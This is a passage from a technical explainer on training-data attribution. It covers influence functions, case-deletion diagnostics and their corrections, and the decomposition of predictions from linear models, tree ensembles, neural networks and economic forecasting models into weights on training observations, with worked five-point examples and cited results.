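In the average loss each observation has a weight of 1/n, so deleting one corresponds to ε = −1/n. Extending the derivative in a straight line to that point estimates the refitted parameters as θ̂ + A⁻¹gᵢ/n. The chain rule then carries the change through to a prediction. If f(θ) is the prediction at the target point and ∇f is its gradient, the leave-one-out effect is approximately

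f(θ̂) − f(θ̂₍₋ᵢ₎) ≈ −∇f′A⁻¹gᵢ / n

The influence-function derivation requires a twice-differentiable loss, parameters at its minimum, and an invertible Hessian. A strictly convex loss, which is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, meets the last condition when its Hessian is positive definite. The losses of deep networks are generally not convex, and their influence estimates can differ badly from the results of retraining without the observation.

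### What the estimate leaves out

For least squares, gᵢ is −2eᵢxᵢ and A is (2/n)X′X. Substituting both into the estimated change in the coefficients gives

b − b₍₋ᵢ₎ ≈ (X′X)⁻¹xᵢeᵢ

The exact deletion identity divides the same right-hand side by 1 − hᵢ. The influence function therefore gives the correct direction of the change in the coefficients but underestimates its size by a factor of 1/(1 − hᵢ).

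At x = 10 the gradient is (0.8, 8), and multiplying it by A⁻¹ gives (−0.56, 0.24). The gradient of the prediction at x = 10 is (1, 10), so the estimated effect is −(−0.56 + 2.4)/5 = −0.368. The true leave-one-out effect is −4.6, which is 1/(1 − 0.92) = 12.5 times the estimate.

The table shows the size of the error by comparing the refitted prediction at x = 10 with the straight-line estimate as the observation's weight falls gradually from 1 (full weight) to 0.

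| Weight of the observation at x = 10 | Refitted prediction | Influence-function estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.40 | 5.40 |
| 0.5 | 5.74 | 5.58 |
| 0.1 | 7.33 | 5.73 |
| 0 | 10.00 | 5.77 |

Halving the observation's weight barely moves the fitted line, because no other observations lie nearby to pull it elsewhere. Most of the movement comes as the last tenth of the weight is removed, so a derivative taken at full weight does not capture it.

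Each observation has its own factor, so the estimates can also rank observations in the wrong order. The next table compares estimated and exact leave-one-out effects at two target points.

| Deleted observation | 1/(1 − h) | Estimate at x = 2 | Exact at x = 2 | Estimate at x = 10 | Exact at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 1.61 | −0.26 | −0.41 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| x = 2 | 1.39 | −0.06 | −0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
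| x = 3 | 1.28 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| x = 4 | 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| x = 10 | 12.5 | 0.02 | 0.20 | −0.37 | −4.60 |

For the prediction at x = 2, the last observation drops from third most influential to least influential. For the prediction at x = 10, it remains the most influential, but it appears to have less than twice the influence of the observation at x = 4, when it actually has 18 times as much.

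The influence function can also estimate the effect of changing an observation's outcome instead of deleting the observation, by moving the weight of 1/n from the old version of the observation to the new one. If the analyst corrects the outcome at x = 10 from 5 to 10, the estimated rise in the fitted value is 0.92 × 5 = 4.6. This estimate is exact because changing an outcome leaves the inputs in place, so the curvature of a squared loss doesn't change.

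### Pregibon's one-step deletion

A better estimate uses the curvature of the loss after the deletion. To minimise a function, Newton's method approximates it with a quadratic that has the same gradient and curvature at the current parameters, then moves to that quadratic's minimum. Software commonly fits a logistic regression by repeating this step until the coefficients stop changing. *Logistic Regression Diagnostics* (Pregibon, 1981) reused quantities from the converged fit to estimate the effect of each deletion, so the diagnostics required little extra computation.

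The estimate starts at the finished fit, removes observation i from the loss and takes a single Newton step. Let πᵢ be the fitted probability that the outcome is 1, let vᵢ = πᵢ(1 − πᵢ), and let V be the diagonal matrix of these values. The Hessian of the total loss is X′VX, and observation i contributes vᵢxᵢxᵢ′ to it. Subtracting that contribution and applying the Sherman–Morrison identity gives

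b − b₍₋ᵢ₎ ≈ (X′VX)⁻¹xᵢ(yᵢ − πᵢ) / (1 − hᵢ), where hᵢ = vᵢxᵢ′(X′VX)⁻¹xᵢ

This has the same form as the deletion identity for least squares, but with a generalised leverage that depends on the fitted probabilities as well as the inputs. The value of vᵢ is 0.25 when the fitted probability is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when it is 0.99. An observation with an extreme input can therefore have low leverage if its fitted probability is close to 0 or 1, whereas in ordinary linear regression an extreme input always has high leverage.

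For least squares, a single Newton step is exact because the loss is quadratic. For logistic regression, the step leaves an error because the values in V would change in a refit. For example, an intercept-only model fitted to ten observations, three of which have the outcome 1, has an intercept equal to the log odds, log(3/7). Deleting one of the three positive outcomes changes the intercept to log(2/7), a decrease of 0.405. The Newton step estimates a decrease of 0.370, and the influence function estimates 0.333.

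The gap can be much wider. If only one of the ten outcomes is 1, deleting it leaves nine zeros, and the fitted log odds fall without limit, whereas the Newton step predicts a fall of 1.11. More generally, according to Breheny's lecture slides on advanced regression, one-step approximations are usually good but may be far off for an observation with very large influence. A large one-step value is therefore a good reason to refit the model without that observation, which takes little computation when there are only one or two to check.

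*Generalized Linear Model Diagnostics Using the Deviance and Single Case Deletions* (Williams, 1987) uses Pregibon's step to estimate how deleting a case changes the deviance, a measure of misfit, in generalized linear models, the wider family that includes logistic regression. Pregibon's diagnostics are still available in standard software, including SAS, which documents them in *The LOGISTIC Procedure*.

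A SAS manual page, *Regression Diagnostics*, includes a version of Cook's distance that multiplies the squared residual, scaled by its variance vᵢ, by h/(1 − h) rather than h/(1 − h)². In linear regression, e²h/(1 − h) is the sum of squared changes in the fitted values of all the *other* observations. Dividing by (1 − h)² instead also counts the change in the deleted observation's own fitted value. At x = 10 in the example, the other four observations account for 1.84 of the total of 23, so almost all of the total comes from the deleted observation.

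### Cook's local influence

Deletion assumes that an observation might be worthless, but an analyst may have a milder worry, such as that one measurement was twice as variable as the rest. In *Assessment of Local Influence*, Cook (1986) proposed studying small changes to a model for their own sake, not as a shortcut to deletion. Cook doubted that the influence curve would help much with this, because an analyst has to construct it, choose among several sample versions and then decide how to reduce the result to one number.

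Cook's alternative starts from the likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to the observed data. Let ω be the weight of an observation, equal to 1 in the original fit, and let ℓ be the log-likelihood under the original model. The likelihood displacement is

LD(ω) = 2[ℓ(θ̂) − ℓ(θ̂_ω)]

where θ̂_ω are the parameters fitted with the changed weight. The displacement is zero at ω = 1 and cannot be negative, so its graph is flat at that point. Cook therefore measured local influence by the graph's curvature. For one observation in a linear regression with known error variance, the curvature is

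C = 2(1 − hᵢ)² pDᵢ

where pDᵢ is Cook's distance multiplied by the number of coefficients. The factor (1 − hᵢ)² removes exactly what separates deletion from the influence function. C is therefore twice the sum of squared changes in the fitted values that the influence function would predict, divided by the error variance.

Cook compared two hypothetical observations that appear equally influential when deleted, each with pDᵢ = 3.5. The first has a leverage of 0.95, a small residual and a curvature of about 0.02. The second has a leverage of 0.01, a large residual and a curvature of 6.9. The error variance of the first could be ten times that of the remaining observations without serious consequences, but the same change to the second could alter the fit substantially.

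In the five-point example, with s² as the error variance, the curvatures are 0.73 at x = 1, 0.60 at x = 4 and 0.44 at x = 10. The observation at x = 10 has by far the largest Cook's distance but only the third-largest curvature. Both rankings are correct, because Cook's distance measures the effect of deleting an observation and curvature measures the effect of slightly changing its weight. Deletion is the relevant test if the outcome at x = 10 might be a typing error. If that outcome is only somewhat less precise than the others, its exact weight hardly affects the fit. Because 1 − hᵢ is never greater than 1, an observation with large local influence must also have a large effect when deleted, but a large deletion effect doesn't imply large local influence.

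Cook also changed all the weights together to find the combination that moves the fit fastest. One dataset paired an observer's estimates of the sizes of 45 snow goose flocks with counts from aerial photographs. The largest curvature was 14.37, compared with Cook's reference value of 2 for a simple random sample. The fit changed fastest when the weights rose for flocks with large positive residuals and fell for flocks with large negative ones, or the reverse. This suggested that the errors grow with flock size and that the problem was the model's assumption of constant variance more than any single flock.

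### Influence sketching: Cook's distance for two million files

Pregibon's formula avoids refitting, but it requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per feature. *Influence Sketching* (Wojnowicz, Cruz and colleagues, 2016) approximates it for a malware classifier with 98,450 features and 2,342,274 training files. The method multiplies the feature table by a random matrix, which replaces the columns with 5,000 random mixtures of them. Leverage depends only on the space that the columns span, so mixtures that span nearly the same space give nearly the same leverages. Each file's score is its squared residual, scaled as in Pregibon's method, times h/(1 − h). Scoring all the files took about an hour and a half on one cloud machine.

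Wojnowicz and colleagues tested the scores by deleting training files, retraining the classifier and measuring its accuracy on 562,066 other files. A logistic regression with a lasso penalty, which sets many coefficients to zero, was 99.47% accurate when trained on all the data. Its accuracy fell only to 99.45% when they deleted about 10% of the training files at random, but to 90.24% when they deleted the same number of the highest-scoring files.

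The drop shows that the scores found a set of files that strongly affected the classifier, but not that each file's score was accurate. The accuracy comparison also did not include deleting the files with the largest residuals, which would have shown how much the leverage term added. Results for smaller deletions are less clear. Removing the 23 highest-scoring files moved the lasso model's coefficients by a total of 4,646, while removing 23 random files moved them by 4,486. Twenty-three random files out of more than two million should hardly matter, so most of the movement in both cases probably comes from instability in the fitting procedure.

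Scores from two independent random matrices had a correlation of 0.9995, so the method is repeatable, though both runs could share the same error. The sketched leverages cannot exceed the true ones, because the mixtures span part of the original space. The formula also assumes a model without a penalty, but Wojnowicz and colleagues applied it to the lasso model and acknowledged that this could seriously distort the scores.

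### Koh and Liang's method

Koh and Liang (2017) credited the influence-function formula to Cook and Weisberg's *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982). They noted that this earlier literature had concentrated on small datasets, including one with 24 observations, fitted with 10 coefficients. Their first test used a handwritten-digit classifier with 7,840 parameters, trained on 55,000 images. Its Hessian has more than 61 million entries, and the computation needed to invert such a matrix grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

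Koh and Liang avoided the inversion by working from the target point. The estimate for every training observation contains the same product, s = A⁻¹∇f, so they computed s once and multiplied it by each training gradient. For the prediction at x = 10 in the example, s is (−0.7, 0.3), and the estimated effect of any observation is −s′gᵢ/5. This formula gives all the estimates for x = 10 in the earlier table.

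Finding s does not require the inverse matrix either. A computer can multiply the Hessian by a given vector in about the time it takes to compute a gradient, without ever storing the Hessian. Koh and Liang used such products in two ways. Conjugate gradients, a standard iterative method, searches for the vector t that minimises ½t′At − t′∇f, and that minimum lies at t = s. Each iteration goes through the whole training set. The cheaper alternative starts from ∇f and repeatedly updates a running estimate of s with the curvature of one randomly chosen observation:

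new estimate = ∇f + old estimate − (curvature of one observation) × old estimate

When the estimate stops changing on average, the first and last terms on the right cancel, so A times the estimate equals ∇f. The updates will diverge unless the loss is first scaled to keep the curvature from being too large.

Koh and Liang usually scored the loss at a test point instead of the prediction, replacing ∇f with the gradient of that loss. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* that a positive value means extra weight on the training observation raises the test loss, so the observation is harmful to that prediction. Scoring the loss introduces another approximation, because the loss is a curved function of the prediction. For the recorded outcome of 5 at x = 10, the influence function estimates that including the observation lowers the squared loss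 by 0.29. The true reduction is 24.84, from 25 to 0.16, so the estimate is 84 times too small, compared with 12.5 times too small for the prediction.

For logistic regression with two classes, the influence of a training observation on the test loss combines three quantities: the model's error on that observation, its error on the test point, and x′A⁻¹xᵢ, where x is the test input. The last term measures how closely the two inputs are related, after allowing for how strongly the other observations constrain the fit. The training error and this last term play the roles of residual and leverage in linear regression. Koh and Liang checked that both matter by classifying handwritten 1s and 7s. Omitting the training error gave too much influence to images that the model already fitted well. Omitting the inverse Hessian made every training image of a 7 appear to help classify a test 7, because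 pixel values are never negative, although many of these images were in fact harmful.

For the leave-one-out check, Koh and Liang chose a test digit that the ten-class model had misclassified and selected the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on its loss. They deleted each image separately, retrained the model and compared the change in loss with the estimate. The two matched closely. The random updates also worked well with ten runs of 5,000 steps each. A single run was noisier but still identified the most influential images.

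This success is less surprising given the size of the factor that the influence function omits, 1/(1 − h). The average leverage h of the 55,000 images cannot exceed 7,840/55,000, or about 0.14, and the penalty on large coefficients lowers it further. The test therefore supports the influence function where there are many more observations than parameters and the omitted factor is usually close to 1.

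Koh and Liang found a different kind of error with a support vector machine. Its hinge loss falls in a straight line and then stays at zero, so the second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner, where it doesn't exist. The Hessian therefore contains no information about how close an observation is to the corner, and the influence estimates were much too large. When Koh and Liang replaced the corner with a very tight curve, only for the influence calculation, the correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining was 0.95. It was still 0.91 with a curve 100 times looser. Besides explaining predictions, they used influence scores to decide which possibly mislabelled observations to check first.

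### Restoring the missing factor

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, revive Pregibon's correction for models with many features. Their rescaled influence function estimates the effect of deleting observation i using the Hessian of the other observations instead of the full Hessian, which amounts to one Newton step. For logistic regression and similar models, this is the ordinary influence estimate divided by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ is the generalised leverage. At x = 10 in the example, this gives −0.368/0.08 = −4.6, the exact answer. Their new step is to add up these single-observation estimates for sets of observations, so one pass through the data is enough to produce an estimate for any set.

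The tests used logistic regressions on two-class problems. For every dataset except Enron, a pretrained network first converted the images, sounds or text into numerical features. The table's last column gives the number of features divided by the number of observations. When this ratio is below 1, it approximates the average leverage the model would have without a penalty on its coefficients.

| Dataset | Classes | Features | Observations | Ratio |
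|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50 | Artificial or natural sounds | 512 | 1,600 | 0.32 |
| CatDog | Cats or dogs | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 |
| AutoTruck | Cars or trucks | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 |
| DogFish | Dogs or fish | 2,048 | 1,800 | 1.14 |
| Enron | Spam or other email | 3,294 | 4,137 | 0.80 |
| IMDB | Positive or negative film reviews | 512 | 40,000 | 0.01 |

On the first five datasets, Rubinstein and Hopkins removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training observations, chosen at random or by rules such as similarity to one another, and refitted the model. They then compared the estimated and actual changes in test predictions, test loss and loss on the original training set. Ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the changes, while the rescaled version was close to the refitted results in nearly every case. It still made visible errors on some datasets, including ESC-50.

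Earlier researchers noticed that influence estimates are often too small but still rank sets of observations well. Omitting the factor 1/(1 − h) explains both findings. The factor is greater than 1 whenever an observation has any leverage, so omitting it makes the estimate too small. If the factor is similar for all observations, every estimate shrinks by about the same proportion and the ranking changes little. On CatDog the factors evidently varied more, since ordinary influence functions ranked the sets incorrectly, as they do for the prediction at x = 2 in the example.

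Rubinstein and Hopkins studied the effect of dimension by reducing the number of IMDB reviews while keeping all 512 features. With many reviews per feature, the ordinary and rescaled influence functions agreed. As the number of reviews fell, the ordinary one became less accurate and the rescaled one remained much more accurate. On DogFish, which has more features than observations, they instead varied the strength of the penalty on large coefficients and found that the ordinary influence function was accurate only when the penalty was strong.

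The penalty helps because it adds curvature that remains after a deletion, so each observation accounts for a smaller share of the total curvature. In the five-point example, adding 10 times the sum of the squared coefficients to the sum of squared residuals lowers the leverage at x = 10 from 0.92 to 0.73 and the missing factor from 12.5 to 3.7.

Another test used poisoned data, which are training observations that someone has planted to change a model's behaviour. Rubinstein and Hopkins took a test image of a car or truck, added it to the training set with the wrong label and trained the classifier. They then estimated how removing the planted image would change the model's output for that same image. Ordinary influence functions tended to underestimate the change, and rescaled ones came much closer. A planted observation can be hard to detect because its residual is small, as with the observation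 at x = 10. Rubinstein and Hopkins do not expect their method to be a secure defence against poisoning in general.

Their theorem bounds the gap between the rescaled estimate for a set of k observations and a full Newton step that removes them all at once. It assumes that each observation's loss is convex, that no observation contributes too much of the gradient or curvature, and that different observations mostly affect different directions in parameter space. It also assumes that the target quantity doesn't depend too strongly on directions where one observation dominates. The bound grows with k². The theorem can apply when there are about as many features as observations, but it can fail to apply to small datasets with high leverage. In the five-point example, its conditions hold only for sets of at most 0.125 observations, so it doesn't cover even one deletion.

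That theorem also does not measure the distance to a refitted model. For a single deletion, the rescaled estimate and the Newton step are the same by definition, and the remaining error comes from the change in curvature as the parameters move. In their paper on Newton steps, Rubinstein and Hopkins analyse this error for logistic regression with normally distributed inputs. With d features, the average error after one random deletion scales as d/n² for the Newton step and d^(3/2)/n² for the ordinary influence function, ignoring logarithmic factors. The Newton step's advantage therefore grows as √d. The proof assumes that d is much smaller than √n, which is not true of any of the six datasets above, although Rubinstein and Hopkins expect similar behaviour outside that range.

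The same paper adds a correction for deleting many observations at random. Deleting k of n observations removes roughly k/n of the curvature, but each rescaled estimate accounts only for the curvature of its own observation. Multiplying the summed estimate by n/(n − k) compensates for the rest. In tests on synthetic data and the film reviews, this second rescaling made the estimates substantially more accurate, especially for large deletions.

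## Can a prediction be written as a sum over training observations?

Case deletion compares two fits. For many models, an analyst can also write the prediction from a single fit exactly as a weighted sum of the training outcomes. The coefficient on each outcome is its observation weight.

### One prediction, two sums

In the five-point example, the prediction at x = 10 is a sum over features: the intercept plus the slope times the input, or 1.4 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.4. Each coefficient is a weighted sum of the outcomes, because b = (X′X)⁻¹X′y. The prediction at a target point z is therefore z′(X′X)⁻¹X′y, and grouping its terms by outcome gives a sum over observations.

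| x | Outcome | Weight at x = 10 | Weight × outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.92 | 4.60 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 5.40 |

The weights are the last row of the hat matrix, and 0.92 is the leverage of the observation at x = 10. In *Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts*, Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber (2025) call the sum over features the primal route to interpretation and the sum over observations the dual route.

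The negative weights come from the way a line tilts. For a straight line, the weight of observation i at target z is

wᵢ = 1/n + (z − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄) / Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²

Raising the outcome at x = 1 by one unit raises the line by 0.20 at the mean input, 4, but also lowers its slope by 0.06. At x = 10, six units above the mean, the lower slope subtracts 0.36, so the prediction falls by 0.16. A negative weight means that the prediction falls when the observation's outcome rises, not that the observation is wrong or harmful.

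Many other sets of weights also give a prediction of 5.4, such as 1.08 on the last outcome and zero on the rest. But only the weights in the table give the line's prediction for every possible set of outcomes at these five inputs. Each weight is therefore also the prediction's sensitivity to the corresponding outcome.

### Ridge and kernel ridge regression

Ridge regression adds λ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the sum of squared residuals, which changes the coefficients to (X′X + λI)⁻¹X′y, where I is the identity matrix. Since (X′X + λI)X′ equals X′(XX′ + λI), the prediction has two equal forms:

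z′(X′X + λI)⁻¹X′y = z′X′(XX′ + λI)⁻¹y

The left-hand form inverts a matrix with one row per coefficient, and the right-hand form inverts a matrix with one row per observation. XX′ contains the inner product of every pair of training inputs, which measures their similarity, and z′X′ contains the similarity of the target point to each training input. In the right-hand form, the product of the terms before y is the row of observation weights.

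With a single training observation, the weight is its similarity to the target divided by the sum of λ and its similarity to itself. If λ is zero, the weight is 1 when the two inputs are identical and −1 when they are exact opposites. With more observations, the inverse matrix also accounts for similarity among the training inputs, so near-duplicates split a weight between them.

Kernel ridge regression replaces the inner product with another similarity measure, called a kernel, and keeps the rest of the formula. A Gaussian kernel, for example, falls quickly towards zero as two inputs move apart. We can subtract the mean outcome of 3 from the outcomes of the five points, then fit a kernel ridge regression with λ = 1 and the kernel exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two inputs. The observation at x = 10 has a similarity of 1 to itself and almost 0 to the others, so the prediction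 there is 3 + ½ × (5 − 3) = 4. In terms of the original outcomes, the weights are 0.6 for the last observation and 0.1 for each of the others, which contribute only through the mean. For the same data, the observation at x = 1 gets a weight of −0.16 or 0.10, depending on how the model measures similarity.

### Shared leaves in a random forest

A regression tree splits the data repeatedly by input values until each observation lies in a final group, or leaf. It predicts the average outcome of the training observations in the target point's leaf, so each of those observations has a weight of one divided by the size of the leaf, and all others have a weight of zero. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, so each observation's weight is the average of its weights across the trees. If the forest trains each tree on a random sample drawn with replacement, the calculation must count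 an observation once for each time it was drawn.

Two single-split trees fit the five points equally well, one splitting between x = 2 and x = 3 and the other between x = 3 and x = 4. Suppose a forest consists of these two trees. At x = 10 they predict 4 and 4.5, so the forest predicts 4.25. The observations at x = 4 and x = 10 share a leaf with the target in both trees and have weights of 5/12 each. The observation at x = 3 shares a leaf with the target in only one tree and has a weight of 1/6.

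Forest weights are never negative and add up to 1, so a forest cannot predict a value outside the range of its training outcomes. The straight line could predict 5.4, above the largest outcome of 5, only because some of its weights were negative.

### Gradient boosting and the AXIL algorithm

Gradient boosting also combines trees but builds them in sequence. It starts from the mean outcome, fits a small tree to the residuals, adds a fraction of that tree's predictions (the learning rate, ν), and repeats with the new residuals. The leaves after the first tree therefore average residuals, not outcomes, and the weights are harder to recover. Geertsema and Lu (2023), in *AXIL*, showed that boosting with squared-error loss still has exact weights once the trees are in place. Let Kₜ be the matrix that turns outcomes into predictions after t trees, and let Wₜ be the matrix that replaces each value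 with the average in its leaf of tree t. Then

Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ + νWₜ(I − Kₜ₋₁)

Every entry of K₀ is 1/n, because the first prediction is the mean. The matrix I − Kₜ₋₁ turns outcomes into residuals, Wₜ averages them within each leaf, and ν scales the averages.

With a million observations, the full matrix would take up 8 terabytes. The 2026 version of the paper avoids building it by working backwards through the trees for one prediction at a time:

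1. Give a balance of 1 to the observation whose prediction needs explaining and 0 to every other observation.
2. For the last tree, average the balances within each leaf and multiply by ν.
3. Add the results to the observations' weights and subtract them from their balances.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each earlier tree, finishing with the first.
5. Add the mean of the remaining balances to every weight, to account for the initial mean.

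Two trees are enough to show this in the five-point example. With ν = 0.5, the first tree puts x = 1 and 2 in one leaf and x = 3, 4 and 10 in the other. The second separates x = 1, 2 and 3 from x = 4 and 10. Together they predict 4.0 at x = 10.

| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting balance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weight from second tree | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
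| Remaining balance | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.250 | 0.750 |
| Weight from first tree | 0 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Remaining balance | 0 | 0 | −0.083 | −0.333 | 0.667 |
| Weight from initial mean | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Total weight | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.133 | 0.383 | 0.383 |

Multiplying each observation's total weight by its outcome and summing the results gives 4.0 again. For a target outside the training data, all balances start at zero. At each tree, the algorithm subtracts the scaled leaf averages as before, then adds ν divided by the leaf size to every observation in the target's leaf. After the last tree, it adjusts all balances by the same amount so that they sum to 1, which gives the weights.

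Explaining a prediction takes one pass through the training observations for each tree, so computing time grows with the number of trees times the number of observations. The algorithm needs the learning rate and a record of which observations fell into which leaf, but no feature values or derivatives. In Geertsema and Lu's timings with 100 trees, explaining ten predictions took about 12 seconds for a million training observations and 121 seconds for ten million.

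The method depends on every step being linear in the outcomes. Absolute-error loss breaks this linearity because it uses only the sign of each residual. Boosted classifiers usually start from the log odds of the average outcome, which is not a weighted sum of the outcomes. Forests that classify by averaging the share of positive cases in each leaf still give predictions that are exact weighted sums of the outcomes.

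### Neural networks

Neural networks admit two related sums, both built on the last hidden layer. This layer turns each input into a list of numbers, fᵢ, which the output layer multiplies by its own weights θ. Geertsema and Lu attribute the first sum, representer points, to work by Yeh and colleagues in 2018. Suppose training minimises the total loss plus λ times the sum of squares of θ, and write L′ᵢ for the rate at which observation i's loss changes with the network's output. If training has converged, the gradient with respect to θ is zero:

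ΣL′ᵢfᵢ + 2λθ = 0

Solving for θ and multiplying by the target's own list f gives the output as a sum over training observations:

θ′f = Σ(−L′ᵢ/2λ) × fᵢ′f

Each term is a training observation's coefficient times that observation's similarity to the target. The formula requires the penalty, because λ appears in the denominator, and it requires training to have converged. It gives the output before any final transformation, such as the conversion of log odds to a probability.

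Representer coefficients differ from observation weights. For squared loss, the coefficient is the residual divided by λ, so an observation that the network fits perfectly contributes nothing to the representer sum. A ridge regression on the five points, with λ = 10 applied to both the intercept and the slope, illustrates the difference. It predicts 5.59 at x = 10, and the sum using representer coefficients and the sum using observation weights both reproduce that figure, apart from rounding.

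| x | Observation weight | Weight × outcome | Residual | Representer contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 1.12 | 3.46 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 1.08 | 1.59 | 6.51 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 3.65 | −0.59 | −5.94 |

The last observation contributes 3.65 to one sum and −5.94 to the other, although both sums equal the prediction exactly. The representer sum describes how the residuals balance the penalty at the fitted coefficients, while the weights describe how the prediction responds to the outcomes. We therefore can't infer what contributions mean from the fact that they add up to the prediction.

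Goulet Coulombe and colleagues obtain observation weights for a network by running a ridge regression of the training outcomes on the outputs of the last hidden layer. They choose λ to match this regression's forecasts as closely as possible to the network's, then apply the ridge formula for the weights. The output layer must be linear, which is usual when the outcome is a number. The match would be exact if training minimised squared error without regularisation and reached the minimum. Early stopping and other devices prevent this in real training, but Goulet Coulombe and colleagues report that the regression always reproduced the forecasts with more than 99% accuracy. For yes-or-no outcomes they use a kernel logistic regression, which gives contributions to the log odds but no weights on the outcomes.

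The construction treats the hidden layers as given. Training an ordinary network also adjusts those layers, so the outcomes affect the features as well as the final regression. Geertsema and Lu prove that, for this reason, no fixed weights can reproduce such a network's predictions for all possible outcomes. For smooth models of this kind, they propose using the derivative of the prediction with respect to each outcome, but they leave open how good the approximation is.

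### Economic forecasts as mixtures of past quarters

Macroeconomists have many variables but few observations. Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber (2026), in slides also titled *Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts*, expand 245 American economic series to 1,732 features by adding lags and moving averages, but have only 252 quarters of data. A list of 1,732 correlated feature contributions is hard to read. The quarters are fewer, they have a natural order, and economists know what happened in them, so an analyst can plot the weights on them as a time series and compare them with recessions and oil shocks.

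These advantages disappear in a large cross-section, a dataset of many separate cases observed at about the same time. The estate agent's table may contain thousands of sales but only three input columns. The sales have no order that would make a plot informative, and examining them one by one would take a long time and reveal little.

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues summarise the weights in two ways. They measure concentration, the share of the total absolute weight that belongs to the largest 5% of weights, and they add up the negative weights, which they compare to short positions in a financial portfolio. The table gives both for forecasts of American inflation one quarter ahead.

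| Model | Concentration, 2020Q3 | Concentration, 2021Q1 | Concentration, 2022Q2 | Negative weights, 2020Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Boosted trees | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Neural network | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.21 | −0.13 |
| Kernel ridge | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.15 | −2.42 |
| Ridge | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.13 | −5.27 |

In the third quarter of 2020, just after the first pandemic lockdowns, inflation was 4.5%. Every model forecast less, and some forecasts were as low as −5%. The weights suggest that the low forecasts came from the financial crisis of 2008–09, when prices had fallen with the economy. The neural network gave the first quarter of 2009 a weight of more than 0.20, and its weights added up to 3.18 instead of 1, which magnified the error. Ridge regression also put negative weights on the high inflation of the late 1970s, which lowered its forecast further.

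Goulet Coulombe and colleagues suggest that an analyst could have removed such implausible contributions by hand and brought the ridge forecast back above zero. But they identified these contributions knowing what inflation turned out to be, and an analyst in 2020 would have had to choose without knowing that.

By early 2021, most models spread their weights widely and forecast inflation close to the historical average of 3.6%, while actual inflation was 4%. Kernel ridge regression drew on both inflation surges of the 1970s and overpredicted inflation. At the peak in the second quarter of 2022, almost all the models drew on the 1970s. The boosted trees and the neural network put their largest weights on the third quarter of 1973 and the fourth quarter of 1978, at the start of the two oil crises. Ridge regression did not draw on the 1970s and failed to predict most of the inflation.

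The weights were most concentrated in the forecast of unemployment for the first quarter of 2009. The largest 5% of weights made up 66% of the total for the boosted trees, which relied mainly on the first quarter of 1975. The neural network spread its weights over every major recession in the data and gave the most accurate forecast.

A convincing historical parallel can still produce a bad forecast. In late 2022 the random forest and the neural network gave heavy weight to the financial crisis and to earlier periods of rapidly rising interest rates, and both forecast a contraction for early 2023 that did not happen. In linear models, the weights can be read as historical judgements only to a limited extent, because they depend only on the inputs and the penalty. With the same inputs and penalty, ridge forecasts of inflation and unemployment give each quarter the same weight. Low concentration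 can also mislead. The ridge weights for 2020Q3 add up to 1, so negative weights totalling −5.27 require positive weights totalling 6.27. The forecast is then a small difference between two large sums, and no short list of quarters can explain it.

### Later uses

In *LGB+*, Goulet Coulombe (2026) applies AXIL to a boosting method that alternates between trees and one-variable linear regressions, so each observation weight divides into a linear part and a tree part. For the second quarter of 2009, the forecast change in unemployment was 0.98 and the actual change was 1.03. The four preceding quarters had a combined weight of 0.35, mostly from the linear part, and the four quarters starting in late 1974 had a combined weight of 0.24, from both parts. For housing starts in the third quarter of 2022, after mortgage rates had roughly doubled, the largest individual weights were on the previous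 quarter and early 1981, another period of high interest rates. The housing crash of 2007–08 had almost no weight, which Goulet Coulombe considers sensible because bad loans caused that crash, not borrowing costs. But the paper presents only three forecasts, selected for their economic interest, and it is easier to explain the weights for a known episode than to predict which quarters will have large ones.

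The 2026 slides list confidence bands for the weights as future work. Without them, an analyst cannot tell whether a weight of 0.04 on one quarter differs reliably from a weight of 0.03 on another.

Some networks contain weights over past periods that look similar but do not decompose the prediction. The trading model in *Macro-aware time series forecasting via hierarchical mixed-frequency attention models* (2026) uses attention, which computes a weighted mix of earlier inputs inside the network, and the paper presents the attention weights on past months as a layer of interpretation. Further nonlinear layers transform the mix before the model produces its output, so multiplying the attention weights by past outcomes would not give that output.

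### Does a large weight mean a large effect of deletion?

For least squares, the leave-one-out effect on any prediction is exactly the observation's weight multiplied by its leave-one-out residual (the deletion identity). For the last observation, the effect on the prediction at x = 10 is 0.92 × (−5) = −4.6, while its contribution to the weighted sum is 0.92 × 5 = +4.6. The signs differ because the outcome is positive but well below what the other four points predict. If the outcome had been 10, the weight would still be 0.92 and the contribution would be 9.2, but deleting the observation would not change any prediction.

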